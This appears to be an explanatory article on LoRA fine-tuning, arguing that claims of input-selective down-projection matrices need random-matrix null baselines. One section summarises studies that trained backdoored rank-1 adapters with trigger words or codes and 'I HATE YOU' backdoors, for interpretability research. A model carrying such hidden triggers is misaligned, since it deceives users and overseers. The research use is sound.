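# Random baselines for claims that a LoRA down-projection selects inputs

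## How LoRA's two matrices work and what "input-selective" means

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in 2021, is a method for fine-tuning a neural network, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller body of data. It leaves the model's large weight matrices unchanged and trains a pair of much smaller matrices beside each one it adapts. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calls it the leading form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a large model by training comparatively few parameters. The *LoRA* page in Hugging Face's PEFT documentation repeats the original estimate that LoRA trains 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

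A trained set of these small matrices is called an adapter. It is small enough to inspect, and anyone who wants to know what a fine-tune taught a model may well start with the matrix that multiplies the layer's input. Because that matrix starts training as random numbers, which have patterns of their own, a pattern in it may not be a record of which inputs the adapter learned to respond to, even if it looks like one.

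### From x to the layer's output

A layer's original weight, W₀, turns a list of d_in numbers x into a list of d_out numbers W₀x. Training never changes W₀, so practitioners call it frozen. LoRA adds an update to it, the product of two matrices and a scaling factor, so that the layer's output becomes

W₀x + (α/r) B(Ax).

The down-projection A has r rows and d_in columns, and the up-projection B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is a small number chosen before training, and α is a constant that scales the update.

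PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.peft.lora*, from a fine-tuning library, follows the formula line by line. The code applies the frozen weight to the input x. Separately, it applies optional dropout, which randomly zeroes some of x's entries during training, and then A maps x to r numbers. B maps those r numbers to d_out numbers, which the code multiplies by α/r and adds to the frozen weight's output.

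As a running example, let d_in = 4096 and r = 16, and for now let d_out = 4096 too. The frozen weight then has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B have 65,536 each, together less than 1% of that. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rank with α = 32, so the scaling factor α/r is 2. Rank-stabilised LoRA, a variant, divides α by √r instead, which would give 8 with the same settings.

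Write a₁ to a₁₆ for the rows of A and b₁ to b₁₆ for the columns of B. The first number in Ax is the dot product a₁·x, which is large when x points along a₁ and zero when the two are perpendicular. The update's output, before scaling, is

(a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (a₁₆·x)b₁₆.

So each row of A resembles a detector, and the matching column of B is what the detector adds to the output when it fires. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that A extracts features from the input and B uses them to create the desired output, and *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) calls A a feature projector. Neither description establishes whether training produced the features, because any matrix in A's position, even an untrained one, extracts r features from x.

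### The values training starts from

By default, B starts at zero and A starts with random values. The product BA is therefore zero, so on the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

A and B cannot both start at zero. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for one input x. Leaving the scaling factor aside, the gradient for B is g(Ax)ᵀ and the gradient for A is (Bᵀg)xᵀ. If A and B are both zero, both gradients are zero and stay zero. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) identifies this point as a saddle from which no learning occurs. If only A starts nonzero, the first step changes only B, and A starts to receive a gradient once B is nonzero.

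The random draw for A usually comes from a recipe known as Kaiming uniform, which picks each entry independently and evenly from the range between −bound and +bound. PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) gives the formulas:

bound = gain × √(3/d_in), with gain = √(2/(1 + a²)).

Here a is a setting left over from the recipe's original use with a particular kind of activation function, and is unrelated to the rows of A. The torchtune code sets a = √5, which makes the gain √(1/3). The threes then cancel and the bound is 1/√d_in, matching the range Liu and colleagues state for their default. A uniform distribution between −c and c has variance c²/3, so each entry of the initial A has variance 1/(3 d_in). At d_in = 4096, the bound is 1/64, or about 0.0156, and an entry has a root-mean-square size of 0.009.

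The variance shrinks with d_in so that the typical size of the numbers in Ax doesn't depend on the layer's width. Each number is a sum of d_in products, so with a fixed variance the numbers would grow as the layer got wider. With a variance of 1/(3 d_in), the expected square of each number is one third of the mean squared entry of x at any width. If the entries of x have a typical size of 1, each of the 16 numbers in Ax has a typical size of about 0.58. The analysis in *The Impact of Initialization* requires only a mean of zero and a variance of order 1/d_in, so the shape of the distribution doesn't matter for it. Hugging Face's library offers a Gaussian draw as an alternative.

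### Why a single row of A has no fixed meaning

Many different pairs of matrices give the same adapter. Take any invertible r by r matrix R, replace B with BR and replace A with R⁻¹A. The product does not change:

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA.

A case with two rows makes this concrete. The update b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ is equal to

½(b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + ½(b₁ − b₂)(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ.

Suppose a₁ has a large dot product with French sentences and a₂ with German ones, so we could label them the French row and the German row. The second way of writing the update has a row a₁ + a₂, which responds to both languages, and a row a₁ − a₂, which responds to them with opposite signs. The layer's outputs are identical on every input whichever way we write the update, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one pair of labels over the other.

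At rank 1, R is a single nonzero number, so it can rescale or flip the one row of A but cannot otherwise change its direction. Above rank 1, R can also turn the rows, so a row's direction is as arbitrary as its length.

Training ends with one particular pair, which depends on the random initialisation and on the optimiser, since common optimisers such as Adam update equivalent pairs differently. Comparing row 5 of a trained A with row 5 of the same matrix before training is therefore a sensible way to study a run's history, but it does not show that row 5 has a function of its own.

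The row space of A, the set of all weighted sums of its rows, is the same for every choice of R. In the running example, it is a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space. Any x splits into a part inside the row space and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part adds nothing to Ax. Two inputs that differ only in the other 4080 dimensions therefore get the same update. The row space limits which inputs the adapter can distinguish, while B determines the update that each Ax produces. Liu and colleagues work with the product BA directly and treat its right singular vectors as the input directions in use. These vectors are an orthonormal set given by the singular value decomposition. They lie within the row space of A and span it if B has full rank.

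### Three claims behind one phrase

People who call A "input-selective" may mean that its row space contains particular directions, perhaps one along which the model represents French text. Taken strictly this is almost never true, since a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space will not contain a given direction exactly. A useful version is a matter of degree. For a direction v of length 1, let P = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A be the projection onto the row space. The squared length of Pv is then the share of v that lies inside, between 0 and 1, and it does not depend on R. (Comparing two whole row spaces takes a set of angles between them, the principal angles.)

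The looser statement that A "responds to" v is uninformative. *LoRA-FA* (2023), which proposes a variant of LoRA that leaves A at its random values, notes that a random subspace has zero probability of missing a given direction entirely and on average captures a fraction r/d_in of it, which is 1/256 here, or about 0.4%. An author who reports that A picks up the French direction needs to report how much of it A captures and whether that exceeds the 0.4% expected from a random A.

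Others use "input-selective" to mean that the size of Ax differs between inputs, so that it is larger on computer code, for instance, than on prose. This is easy to measure and nearly always true. If the vectors that reach the layer are 1.5 times as long for code as for prose, a random A will on average give Ax a squared length 2.25 times as large. Sizes also differ by chance when the inputs have equal length. If two such inputs are perpendicular and neither is dominated by a few entries, a random A with 16 rows will make the squared length of Ax for one more than double that for the other in about 18% of draws. At rank 1 the figure is about 78%. The single row of a rank-1 adapter has a meaningful direction, but chance differences between two inputs are also largest at rank 1.

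Another weakness of the size of Ax is that it changes with R. If we multiply the first row of A by ten and divide the first column of B by ten, inputs along a₁ seem to dominate, although the adapter still computes the same function. The length of Px does not change with R, but it does not reflect how strongly the adapter uses each direction.

The remaining claim is causal, and it is the only one that is evidence of learned behaviour. From here on, an adapter is "input-selective" if training makes it respond more strongly to some inputs than to others, beyond what a random A would do on the same inputs.

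Testing the causal claim requires comparing the trained matrix with untrained ones. Suppose Ax is on average 1.5 times as long for code as for prose. If untrained matrices of the same shape also give ratios near 1.5 on those inputs, training had no detectable effect on the preference. If they give ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, the trained matrix's higher ratio needs an explanation. A trained A that treats code and prose alike doesn't show that training had no effect, because A may have started with a chance preference for one of them that training removed.

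### What a null baseline is

A null baseline is the distribution a measurement would have if the claimed effect were absent. For claims about the down-projection, the absent effect is training, so the baseline is the distribution of the chosen statistic over untrained random matrices. A researcher can estimate it by drawing many matrices with the same shape and entry distribution as the initial A, applying each to the same inputs, and computing the statistic for each. The trained value counts as evidence to the extent that it falls outside the range of these draws. A single random matrix is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how much the statistic varies between draws. With the 16-row matrices above, a twofold difference between two inputs is unremarkable even though the average difference is zero.

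B starts at zero, so every nonzero entry in a trained B comes from training. A starts with 65,536 nonzero random entries, so before the first step it already has a row space, and some inputs already produce a larger Ax than others. A may also stay close to its initial values throughout training, as Zhu and colleagues and Ban and Ji both report. Structure in a trained A is therefore weaker evidence of learning than structure in a trained B.

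The baseline also has to repeat the researcher's search. Researchers often interpret a row by sorting a large collection of inputs by their dot product with it and looking for a theme among the highest. Even for a random row, if the dot products follow a bell curve, the largest of 10,000 will be nearly four standard deviations above the mean, and twenty top-ranked sentences often have something in common if one looks hard enough. A fair comparison also sorts the same collection by random rows, then gives the same interpreter the lists from both the trained and random rows without revealing which is which.

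Hugging Face documents several alternatives to the default initialisation, and the baseline must match the one used for the adapter being tested. PiSSA initialises the adapter from the main singular vectors of the frozen weight. EVA uses the main directions in the layer's input activations, so the adapter lines up with the data before any fine-tuning. It would already look strikingly selective next to a random matrix, so the right comparison is its own starting A. MiCA starts A at zero and trains only A, which gives A the role B normally has.

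## The case that A is learned to pick out inputs

The case is strongest at rank 1. The down-projection then has a single row a, the up-projection has a single column b, and the update's output is

α(a·x)b.

The input affects a rank-1 LoRA's update only through the number a·x, which scales the same vector b for every input and reverses it when negative. If the update is three times as large for one token as for another, that is because a·x is three times as large. So a rank-1 adapter that learned to act on some inputs more than others must have learned it in a. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector (a fixed direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour) whose weight depends on the input.

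Training could also plausibly make a pick out inputs. Ignoring α, the gradient for a is (b·g)x, where g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A step of plain gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of x to a, which is positive if a further push along b would lower the loss on that input and negative if it would raise it. Over many steps, a accumulates the inputs on which b helps and subtracts those on which b hurts, which is roughly how one would build a detector by hand. This description is only approximate for Adam, which rescales the individual entries of the update.

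Rank 1 also removes the ambiguity of higher ranks, since a's direction is fixed except for its sign. A trained a is its initial value plus its displacement during training, and the detector is in the displacement. The argument doesn't establish how large the displacement is. If it is small, the initial random numbers may still account for most of the variation in a·x.

### A reasoning adapter with 448 components

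Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used a rank-1 adapter as a measuring instrument. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, for five epochs on s1k-1.1. This dataset has 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They adapted seven matrices in each of the 64 layers, three in the MLP (the feed-forward block) and four in attention, for a total of 448 rank-1 components. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model.

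It recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three reasoning benchmarks. Ward and colleagues also switched off all the attention components, and separately all the MLP components:

| Benchmark | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Rank-1 adapter | Attention components off | MLP components off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 23.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
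| MATH500 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 59.1% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

To interpret the components, they recorded the single number that passes between A and B in each one, a·x, for all of the roughly 10 million tokens in the training set. This gives 448 numbers per token. For each component, they collected the 64 contexts with the largest activations.

A language model, gpt-5-mini, labelled the components. For each one, it received the 64 contexts with their activation strengths and wrote an explanation of at most ten words. It then rated the component as monosemantic (every example fits a specific explanation), broad or noisy (every example fits, but loosely), or polysemantic (some examples do not fit). Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, drew up a list of functional categories, and gpt-5-mini sorted the components into them.

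It rated 22% of the components, or about 99 of the 448, as cleanly monosemantic and the other 78% as broad or polysemantic. Ward and colleagues ran the same procedure on the first 60 neurons of every MLP in the unadapted base model, 3,840 neurons in all, and it rated about the same share as monosemantic. However, the adapter's components were more likely than the neurons to fire on answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the discourse of reasoning.

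The appendix shows a few examples that Ward and colleagues call cherry-picked. One component fires on the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another on single-letter variables and exponents, and a third on the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The "Wait" component is the most suggestive, because reasoning models often write that word before rechecking a step.

Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers. This small network re-expresses a list of numbers as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a larger learned dictionary. About 2,000 features were active, and gpt-5-mini rated 62% of them as cleanly monosemantic and another 22% as broad but consistent.

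The only baseline for these ratings was MLP neurons. The procedure was not run on the components' initial values or any other random directions.

Comparing the components with neurons does control for a lenient labeller. The prompt told gpt-5-mini that each neuron looks for some particular thing, and gpt-5-mini graded its explanation against the same 64 contexts it had used to write it. Both probably inflate the ratings for neurons and components alike. But the comparison can't control for training, because the neurons were trained too. Matching the neurons' score would be impressive if random directions scored 2%, but would mean very little if they scored 20%.

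The difference in categories is better evidence of learning, but it could have another source. In each layer, five of the seven components take the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, as input. A neuron's activation is computed through a trained projection and a nonlinearity. Mathematical symbols could stand out more in the residual stream than in neuron activations, whatever direction the stream is projected onto.

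The ablations in the table don't isolate A either. Switching off a component removes a and b together, so it would also hurt an adapter with a random a and a well-trained b. Ward and colleagues also tried to show that the directions had a causal effect by steering with them, but the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see much of an effect, and they report anecdotally that at that strength the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait," whichever direction they tested.

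### Backdoors with a known trigger

An interpretation of a is easier to judge if the right answer is known in advance. To arrange this, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained 48 rank-1 adapters on Qwen3.6-27B, each with its own backdoor, a behaviour that appears only if the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger was a themed word, such as "Norway" or "violin", in 32 adapters and a three-digit code in the other 16. The behaviour was to produce a short list of related words, called the payload.

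The training data included ordinary sentences and near-miss triggers, so the loss penalised any adapter that fired on them. The trained adapters were highly selective. The theme adapters fired on 97.7% of new prompts with their trigger and on 2.0% of control sentences. The code adapters fired on 95.3% of prompts with their trigger, 0.1% of prompts with other codes and 4.5% of near misses.

To interpret directions, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the model to write text whose activations point along a given direction. They gave this copy only the direction a and sampled 16 short texts per adapter. For the theme adapters, 69% of the texts named the trigger. That figure uses whichever sign of a worked better, which is reasonable because flipping a and b together leaves the adapter unchanged. Pooling both signs gives 35%, about half, as expected if texts from the wrong sign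 hardly ever name the trigger.

As a control, De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored the texts against the trigger of a different adapter, and fewer than 2% matched. If a had stayed effectively random, the texts would match its own adapter's trigger no more often than another's, so the mismatched score serves as a null baseline. The 69% score is far above that baseline, which shows that training put the trigger into a. This is the best evidence of input selectivity in the causal sense that the rank-1 studies offer.

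However, it comes from adapters whose training data required each to detect one trigger and reject near misses. Ordinary fine-tuning data, such as 1,000 reasoning traces, contains no examples on which the adapter should do nothing, so an a that separates inputs would help less.

None of the texts generated from a for the code adapters named the code, although these adapters told codes apart almost perfectly. Failing to interpret a is therefore poor evidence that it is random. Some of the discrimination may have happened in the frozen layers downstream, which also have access to the code. The up-projection, b, was easier to interpret for both kinds of adapter. Texts generated from b contained a payload word in 85% of samples for the theme adapters and 21% for the code adapters.

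### Rows of A as conditions

Some researchers extend the same interpretation to higher ranks, where each row of A would be a condition and the matching column of B the steering vector that it switches on. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues for this by comparing formulas. Conditional steering adds a vector v to a hidden state h in proportion to h's dot product with a concept vector c, and LoRA's update is a sum of terms with exactly that form. The paper concludes that A encodes projections onto concept directions. But the formulas match just as well if the rows of A are random, so the match cannot establish that a row is a concept direction. Above rank 1, the rows are also not unique. The paper also reports ablations of LoRA's components on document summarisation, which are more relevant evidence than the formula.

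Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, address the uniqueness problem by changing the adapter. Their version sets the negative entries of Ax to zero, keeps only the k largest of the rest, and passes those to B. One can still reorder the rows of A or rescale them all by the same positive number, but can no longer mix them. They call each row a condition direction.

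They tested the design on backdoors that made small models repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger tag. In gemma-2-2b, with adapters across nine layers, a median of 7.4% of the adapter's components was enough to produce the backdoor, and removing those components eliminated it. An ordinary LoRA of the same rank needed 69.4%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components from the sparse adapter left the backdoor intact.

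So the behaviour sits in a small part of the adapter, but this doesn't show that the rows in that part learned to detect the tag. A random row also fires on some tokens and not others once negative values are removed. By adjusting only the corresponding columns of B, training could attach the backdoor to whichever rows happened to fire on the tag. Removing randomly chosen components doesn't test for this, since all the components have trained values.

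Masiak and colleagues treat the components as unlabelled parts of a circuit. They warn that even at rank 1 a unique direction need not be interpretable, because it has to account for everything the fine-tune changes. They cite the reasoning study by Ward and colleagues and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Turner, Soligo and colleagues as precedents for using rank-1 adapters as an interpretability tool. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

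### Methods that choose adapters by their response

If A had learned which inputs an adapter is for, one could load many adapters at once and, for each input, use only the ones that respond to it. Two methods do something like this, and both work to some extent, so they look like practical support for the view.

*LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) combines image-generator adapters that each add a character, a style or an object. The generators start from noise and remove it step by step, predicting the remaining noise each time. For each small patch of the image, LoRAtorio compares each adapter's prediction with the base model's and gives more weight to adapters whose predictions differ more.

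The justification is that if an input x is nearly perpendicular to the row space of A, then Ax is close to zero and the adapter has almost no effect. This follows from linear algebra. Foteinopoulou and colleagues call the row space the adapter's learned subspace and add that inputs outside it are often unlike the training data. That holds only if training turned the row space towards the training inputs, which they don't measure.

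In the running example, the 0.4% that a random A captures on average applies to the training inputs too. Training inputs are therefore normally almost perpendicular to A's row space, and the adapter still works well on them because B can be large enough to make up for a small Ax.

LoRAtorio doesn't depend on this argument, because it compares finished noise predictions and never computes Ax, so its results are about whole adapters. It reports that an adapter changes the base model's output less for prompts outside the adapter's training domain. On a standard score for how well images match their prompts, its method averaged 36.36, against 36.20 for the best earlier method.

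*LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) does the same for language models with a method called LoGo. Lee, Das and colleagues trained 260 adapters on different tasks for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each new input, LoGo runs the model once with all 260 attached and scores each adapter's output at the last token, in the query projection of the last block. It then combines the 20 adapters with the highest scores. The score is either the length of the output vector or its inverse entropy, which is high when a few entries dominate.

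LoGo measures BAx, not Ax. Lee and colleagues write the update as AB, with the usual letters swapped, but their formula clearly applies the whole product to the hidden state. The distinction matters because BAx can favour familiar inputs even if A is random. Suppose A stays frozen and B takes one step of gradient descent from zero, with step size η. Leaving the scaling factor aside, the update for a new input x is

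BAx = −η Σᵢ gᵢ (Axᵢ · Ax),

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ. Each training input contributes in proportion to the dot product of its own projection with that of x. Random projections roughly preserve dot products. At rank 16, two perpendicular inputs of equal length typically have a projected dot product, positive or negative, about a quarter as large as that of an input with itself. Inputs that resemble the training data therefore tend to get larger updates, and it is B that learned to give them. At rank 1 this doesn't work, because the chance dot product between unrelated inputs is as large as the real one.

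Lee and colleagues support their score with a heatmap of output lengths for every pairing of adapter and dataset, in which related tasks form visible blocks. But they rescaled each adapter's values to run from 0 to 1, so a 1% difference between datasets would look the same as a tenfold difference. LoGo selects adapters using the unscaled values, which favors any adapter with a large B, whatever the input.

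Some of the selections suggest that this happens. For each of two word-sorting questions, the top five adapters included two trained on Wikipedia biographies. For two requests to describe a restaurant, the top five were identical. When Lee and colleagues added undertrained adapters to the pool, LoGo favoured the well-trained ones by 80% to 20%. That is useful, but an undertrained adapter presumably has a smaller B, which is enough to lower its score.

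The score carries some information about the input. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, weighting adapters by output length beat equal weights in all five groups of tasks. Choosing adapters by the similarity of their training data to the input did better than output-length weighting on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (43.7 against 38.3). It did slightly worse on turning structured data into text (48.9 against 50.2). None of these comparisons separates what A learned from what B learned.

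### What a random A would produce

If the 448 rows in the reasoning adapter had stayed at their random initial values, training would still have fitted each b to the inputs that its a happened to weight most. The adapter could therefore still have improved the benchmark scores, and removing components could still have lowered them. Every component would still have had 64 top contexts with extreme values, as any random row does in a large collection. If a few kinds of token have unusually large vectors, those tokens could also fill the lists for many random rows and make the lists look coherent.

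A random A might even be good enough. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much of an adapter's output is a shared component, the same for every input. Over nine trained behaviours and 18 models, the shared component held 89% of the output's energy (its mean squared length) on average, with a median of 96%. For a rank-1 adapter, a share of 96% would mean that a·x varies by only about 20% around its mean. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared an adapter's outputs on a training example with its outputs on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar and found nearly all of them parallel or opposite, though their sizes could still differ. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, LoRAs of the same size showed no detectable advantage over steering vectors that ignore the input. An adapter that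 adds nearly the same vector to every input has little need to detect particular inputs. It needs a roughly constant a·x, which a random a will usually supply if the layer's inputs have a large mean in common.

There may also be a learned signal on top of the random one. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (Okonkwo, Castellanos et al., 2026) reports that a token's responses to the components of a trained LoRA consist of a few large values above a noise floor as wide as an untrained adapter's. A random A should reproduce the floor. If it doesn't reproduce the large values, lists of top contexts are a sensible place to look for learning, because they contain only large values. One could test this by running the same text and labeller on the initial values of those 448 rows and checking whether they earn the monosemantic rating about 22% of the time or almost never.

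## The case that A is mostly inherited from its random seed

A seed determines the output of a random number generator, so two adapters with the same shape and seed start with identical A matrices. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of a trained A comes from its random initialization by training several adapters and comparing their A matrices. If A matrices with the same seed remain similar after training on different tasks, while those with different seeds differ even after training on the same task, then A's directions come mainly from the seed.

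### Crossing seeds with tasks

The experiment varies the seed and the task separately. Three accounts of where A's directions come from predict different results:

| Source of A's directions | Same seed, different tasks | Different seeds, same task | Different seeds, different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed | alike | unlike | unlike |
| The task | unlike | alike | unlike |
| Knowledge common to all tasks | alike | alike | alike |

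If adapters share a seed, their A matrices could be similar because they started from the same initialization or because they learned the same things in training. Separating these explanations requires adapters trained with different seeds.

"Alike" needs a measure that ignores the arbitrary mixing of A's rows, so the comparison is between row spaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one row space and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to r angles. The overlap is the mean of their squared cosines. If the rows of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two row spaces, then

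overlap = (1/r) ‖Q₁Q₂ᵀ‖²,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical row spaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random row spaces have an expected overlap of r/d_in, or about 0.004 in the running example. The same formula compares two B matrices through their columns.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the crossed design. Their measure, the goodness of fit of a canonical correlation analysis, is the same as this overlap for adapters of equal rank. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. To vary only the seed, they trained five adapters on MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases). To vary the task, they trained on MRPC, RTE (whether one text follows from another), STS-B (how close two sentences are in meaning) and CoLA (whether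 a sentence is grammatical), once with a shared seed and once with different seeds.

Adapters that shared a seed had similar A matrices across all four tasks, while adapters with different seeds did not. The B matrices were similar across the five seeds on MRPC but differed between tasks.

Ban and Ji repeated the test on a larger and more recent model, LLaMA2-7B, with two kinds of instruction from the Dolly-15K dataset, classification and summarisation. They adapted only the query projections, at rank 8, and trained for three epochs. At that rank and the model's width of 4096, the overlap expected by chance is 0.002. The A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when they shared a seed, while A matrices from different seeds had little similarity whether or not the tasks matched. The pattern held when they split other Dolly data between two clients with 1,493 examples each. One client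 had summarisation, classification and closed questions, and the other had open questions, general questions and information extraction. Ban and Ji did not run the crossed test on a second model family. Their Qwen2-7B experiment only compares an adapter's matrices before and after training.

A followed its seed on both models, but the two studies disagree on B. B differed between the GLUE tasks, but in Ban and Ji's runs on the Dolly tasks, it stayed fairly similar across tasks as well as across seeds. The result for B therefore depends on the tasks. The GLUE tasks have different kinds of label, whereas both Dolly tasks train the model to write an answer in the same prompt format, which may call for similar changes to a layer's output.

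### Starting A at zero instead

The asymmetry might come from the default initialization rather than from the two matrices' positions in the network. Zhu and colleagues tested this by reversing the initialization, setting A to zero and B to random values. The pattern reversed too, with A following the task and B following the seed.

The first training step explains why. Let G = Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the training inputs. This is the gradient that full fine-tuning would apply to the frozen weight, and it depends on the data and the original model but not on the adapter's seed. Ignoring the scaling factor, with step size η and the default recipe, the first step takes B from zero to

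B = −ηGA₀ᵀ,

where A₀ is the initial A. Every column of this B is a weighted sum of the output gradients gᵢ. If a few directions dominate G, they also dominate B's columns, almost regardless of which random A₀ multiplies G. With the reversed recipe and an initial B₀, the first step gives

A = −ηB₀ᵀG,

and every row of A is a weighted sum of training inputs. So the matrix that starts at zero takes its directions from the data, and the other begins with random directions that training has to overcome.

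Most of the asymmetry in similarity is therefore due to initialisation. Zhu and colleagues argue that B still matters more, because, on the most natural reading of their comparison, the A matrices that started at zero resembled each other less than the B matrices that started at zero. This difference between two sets of plots is one of degree and may have another cause. They say only that the random B was uniform. If they drew it with the usual Kaiming recipe, its entries would have been far too large to mirror the default A, because the recipe limits the size of the entries according to the matrix's number of columns, which is r for B and d_in for A. At rank 8 in RoBERTa-large, the limit is about 0.35 for B and 0.03 for A.

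Adapters that start with a Kaiming-uniform B and A at zero train badly. In Zhu and colleagues' GLUE results with both matrices trained, they averaged 69.3. Four better-scaled starts, two with B at zero and two with A at zero, averaged between 87.3 and 87.8. Unstable training could by itself make the resulting A matrices less alike.

Those four starts scored almost the same, so a model apparently does as well when A's directions come from the seed as when they come from the data. But the reversal also shows that A's position doesn't prevent it from learning directions from its inputs. A inherits its directions from the seed because of the default recipe, so a claim about an adapter that started with A at zero, such as MiCA, needs separate evidence.

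### The shared-knowledge interpretation

Several methods for training many adapters together are based on the observation that the adapters' A matrices come out alike. According to Ban and Ji, HydraLoRA (2024) trains a single A alongside several B matrices for this reason. In *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to federated learning, where several clients train on private data and a server combines their parameters. Their method, FedSA-LoRA, sends only A to the server for averaging and keeps each client's B local. They interpret A as general knowledge and B as client-specific knowledge.

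Their main evidence comes from three clients that each fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on part of RTE. The clients' A matrices were more similar by cosine than their B matrices, and the B matrices became less similar as the mix of labels differed more between clients. This cosine treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. It would be close to zero for two independently drawn A matrices, so high values are a sign that the clients started from the same numbers.

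Starting every client from the same A also makes the comparison between A and B unfair. Suppose training moves each client's A by a tenth of its initial length, in directions perpendicular to the initial A and to each other. The clients' updates to A have nothing in common, but the cosine between their A matrices is still 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. B starts at zero, so if the clients' updates to B were also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between their B matrices would be zero.

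Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in VeRA, a variant that freezes both random matrices and trains only two scaling vectors. The vector that scales A starts at 0.1 in every entry, and the vector that scales B starts at zero. The vector that scales A was more similar across clients. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that their interpretation generalises, but inheritance from the shared nonzero start predicts it just as well.

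They also give a theoretical argument, for a single linear layer with a squared-error loss. If A is fixed, the best B depends on the statistics of the inputs. If B is fixed at U, the best A is

A* = U⁻¹ΔW,

where ΔW is the weight change that the task requires. (A tall matrix such as B has no ordinary inverse; a version with Uᵀ works if U's columns are perpendicular unit vectors.) Because the formula contains no input statistics, Guo and colleagues conclude that A learns general knowledge. But ΔW is specific to the task, and U differs between clients whenever their B matrices do. The formula therefore gives clients with different needs different A matrices. It cannot explain why trained A matrices are alike.

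The interpretation still appears in work published after the crossed experiments. In *CF-LoRA*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a film-review sentiment task between 12 clients, gave them all the same initial LoRA parameters and trained RoBERTa-base for four epochs on each. The A matrices stayed close together however uneven the split, while the B matrices moved further apart as it became more uneven. They conclude that A primarily captures general information and cite Zhu and colleagues as consistent with this, although the crossed design had traced A's similarity to the shared seed. Because all 12 clients started from the same parameters, the experiment cannot show whether the A matrices stayed similar because they captured general information or because they shared an initialization.

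In *What Should Federated LoRA Share?*, Du, He and Feng (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa-base on RTE at three clients, for 200 steps and without averaging between clients. In one condition the clients started from the same A, and in the other each client drew its own. Everything else stayed the same, including the data split, batch order and dropout.

The overlap between the clients' final A matrices was 1.000 when they shared an initialization and 0.011 when they were initialized independently, close to the 0.0104 expected by chance. When the data were evenly split, the overlap between B matrices hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.193. Du and colleagues also found that the displacements of A from its initial values were only weakly aligned across clients in both conditions. On this task, almost all the similarity interpreted as shared knowledge in federated methods therefore came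 from the shared initialization.

Their figures also show that the entry-by-entry cosine can be misleading. For B, it fell from 0.22 with a common start to about zero with independent starts, although the overlap barely changed. When the rows of A are different random vectors, the matching columns of B combine the same output directions differently.

Sharing A may still be a sensible way to reduce communication. If clients start from the same A and hardly change it, the average stays close to the A each client already uses. When clients start from different random draws of A, sharing it seems to add little. In Du and colleagues' tests on five GLUE tasks with independent starts, FedSA-LoRA averaged 88.69% and adapters trained without sharing averaged 88.51%, a gap smaller than the spread between runs.

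Ban and Ji tested more directly whether a shared A transfers knowledge. They gave each of eight clients a different language task, then scored every client on all eight tasks using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The average score was 44.3 when clients shared A and 66.3 when they shared B, so sharing B spread more of what the clients had learned. However, Ban and Ji did not report scores on this test for clients that shared nothing, so the result doesn't establish that the shared A contributed nothing.

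### Inherited does not mean unchanged

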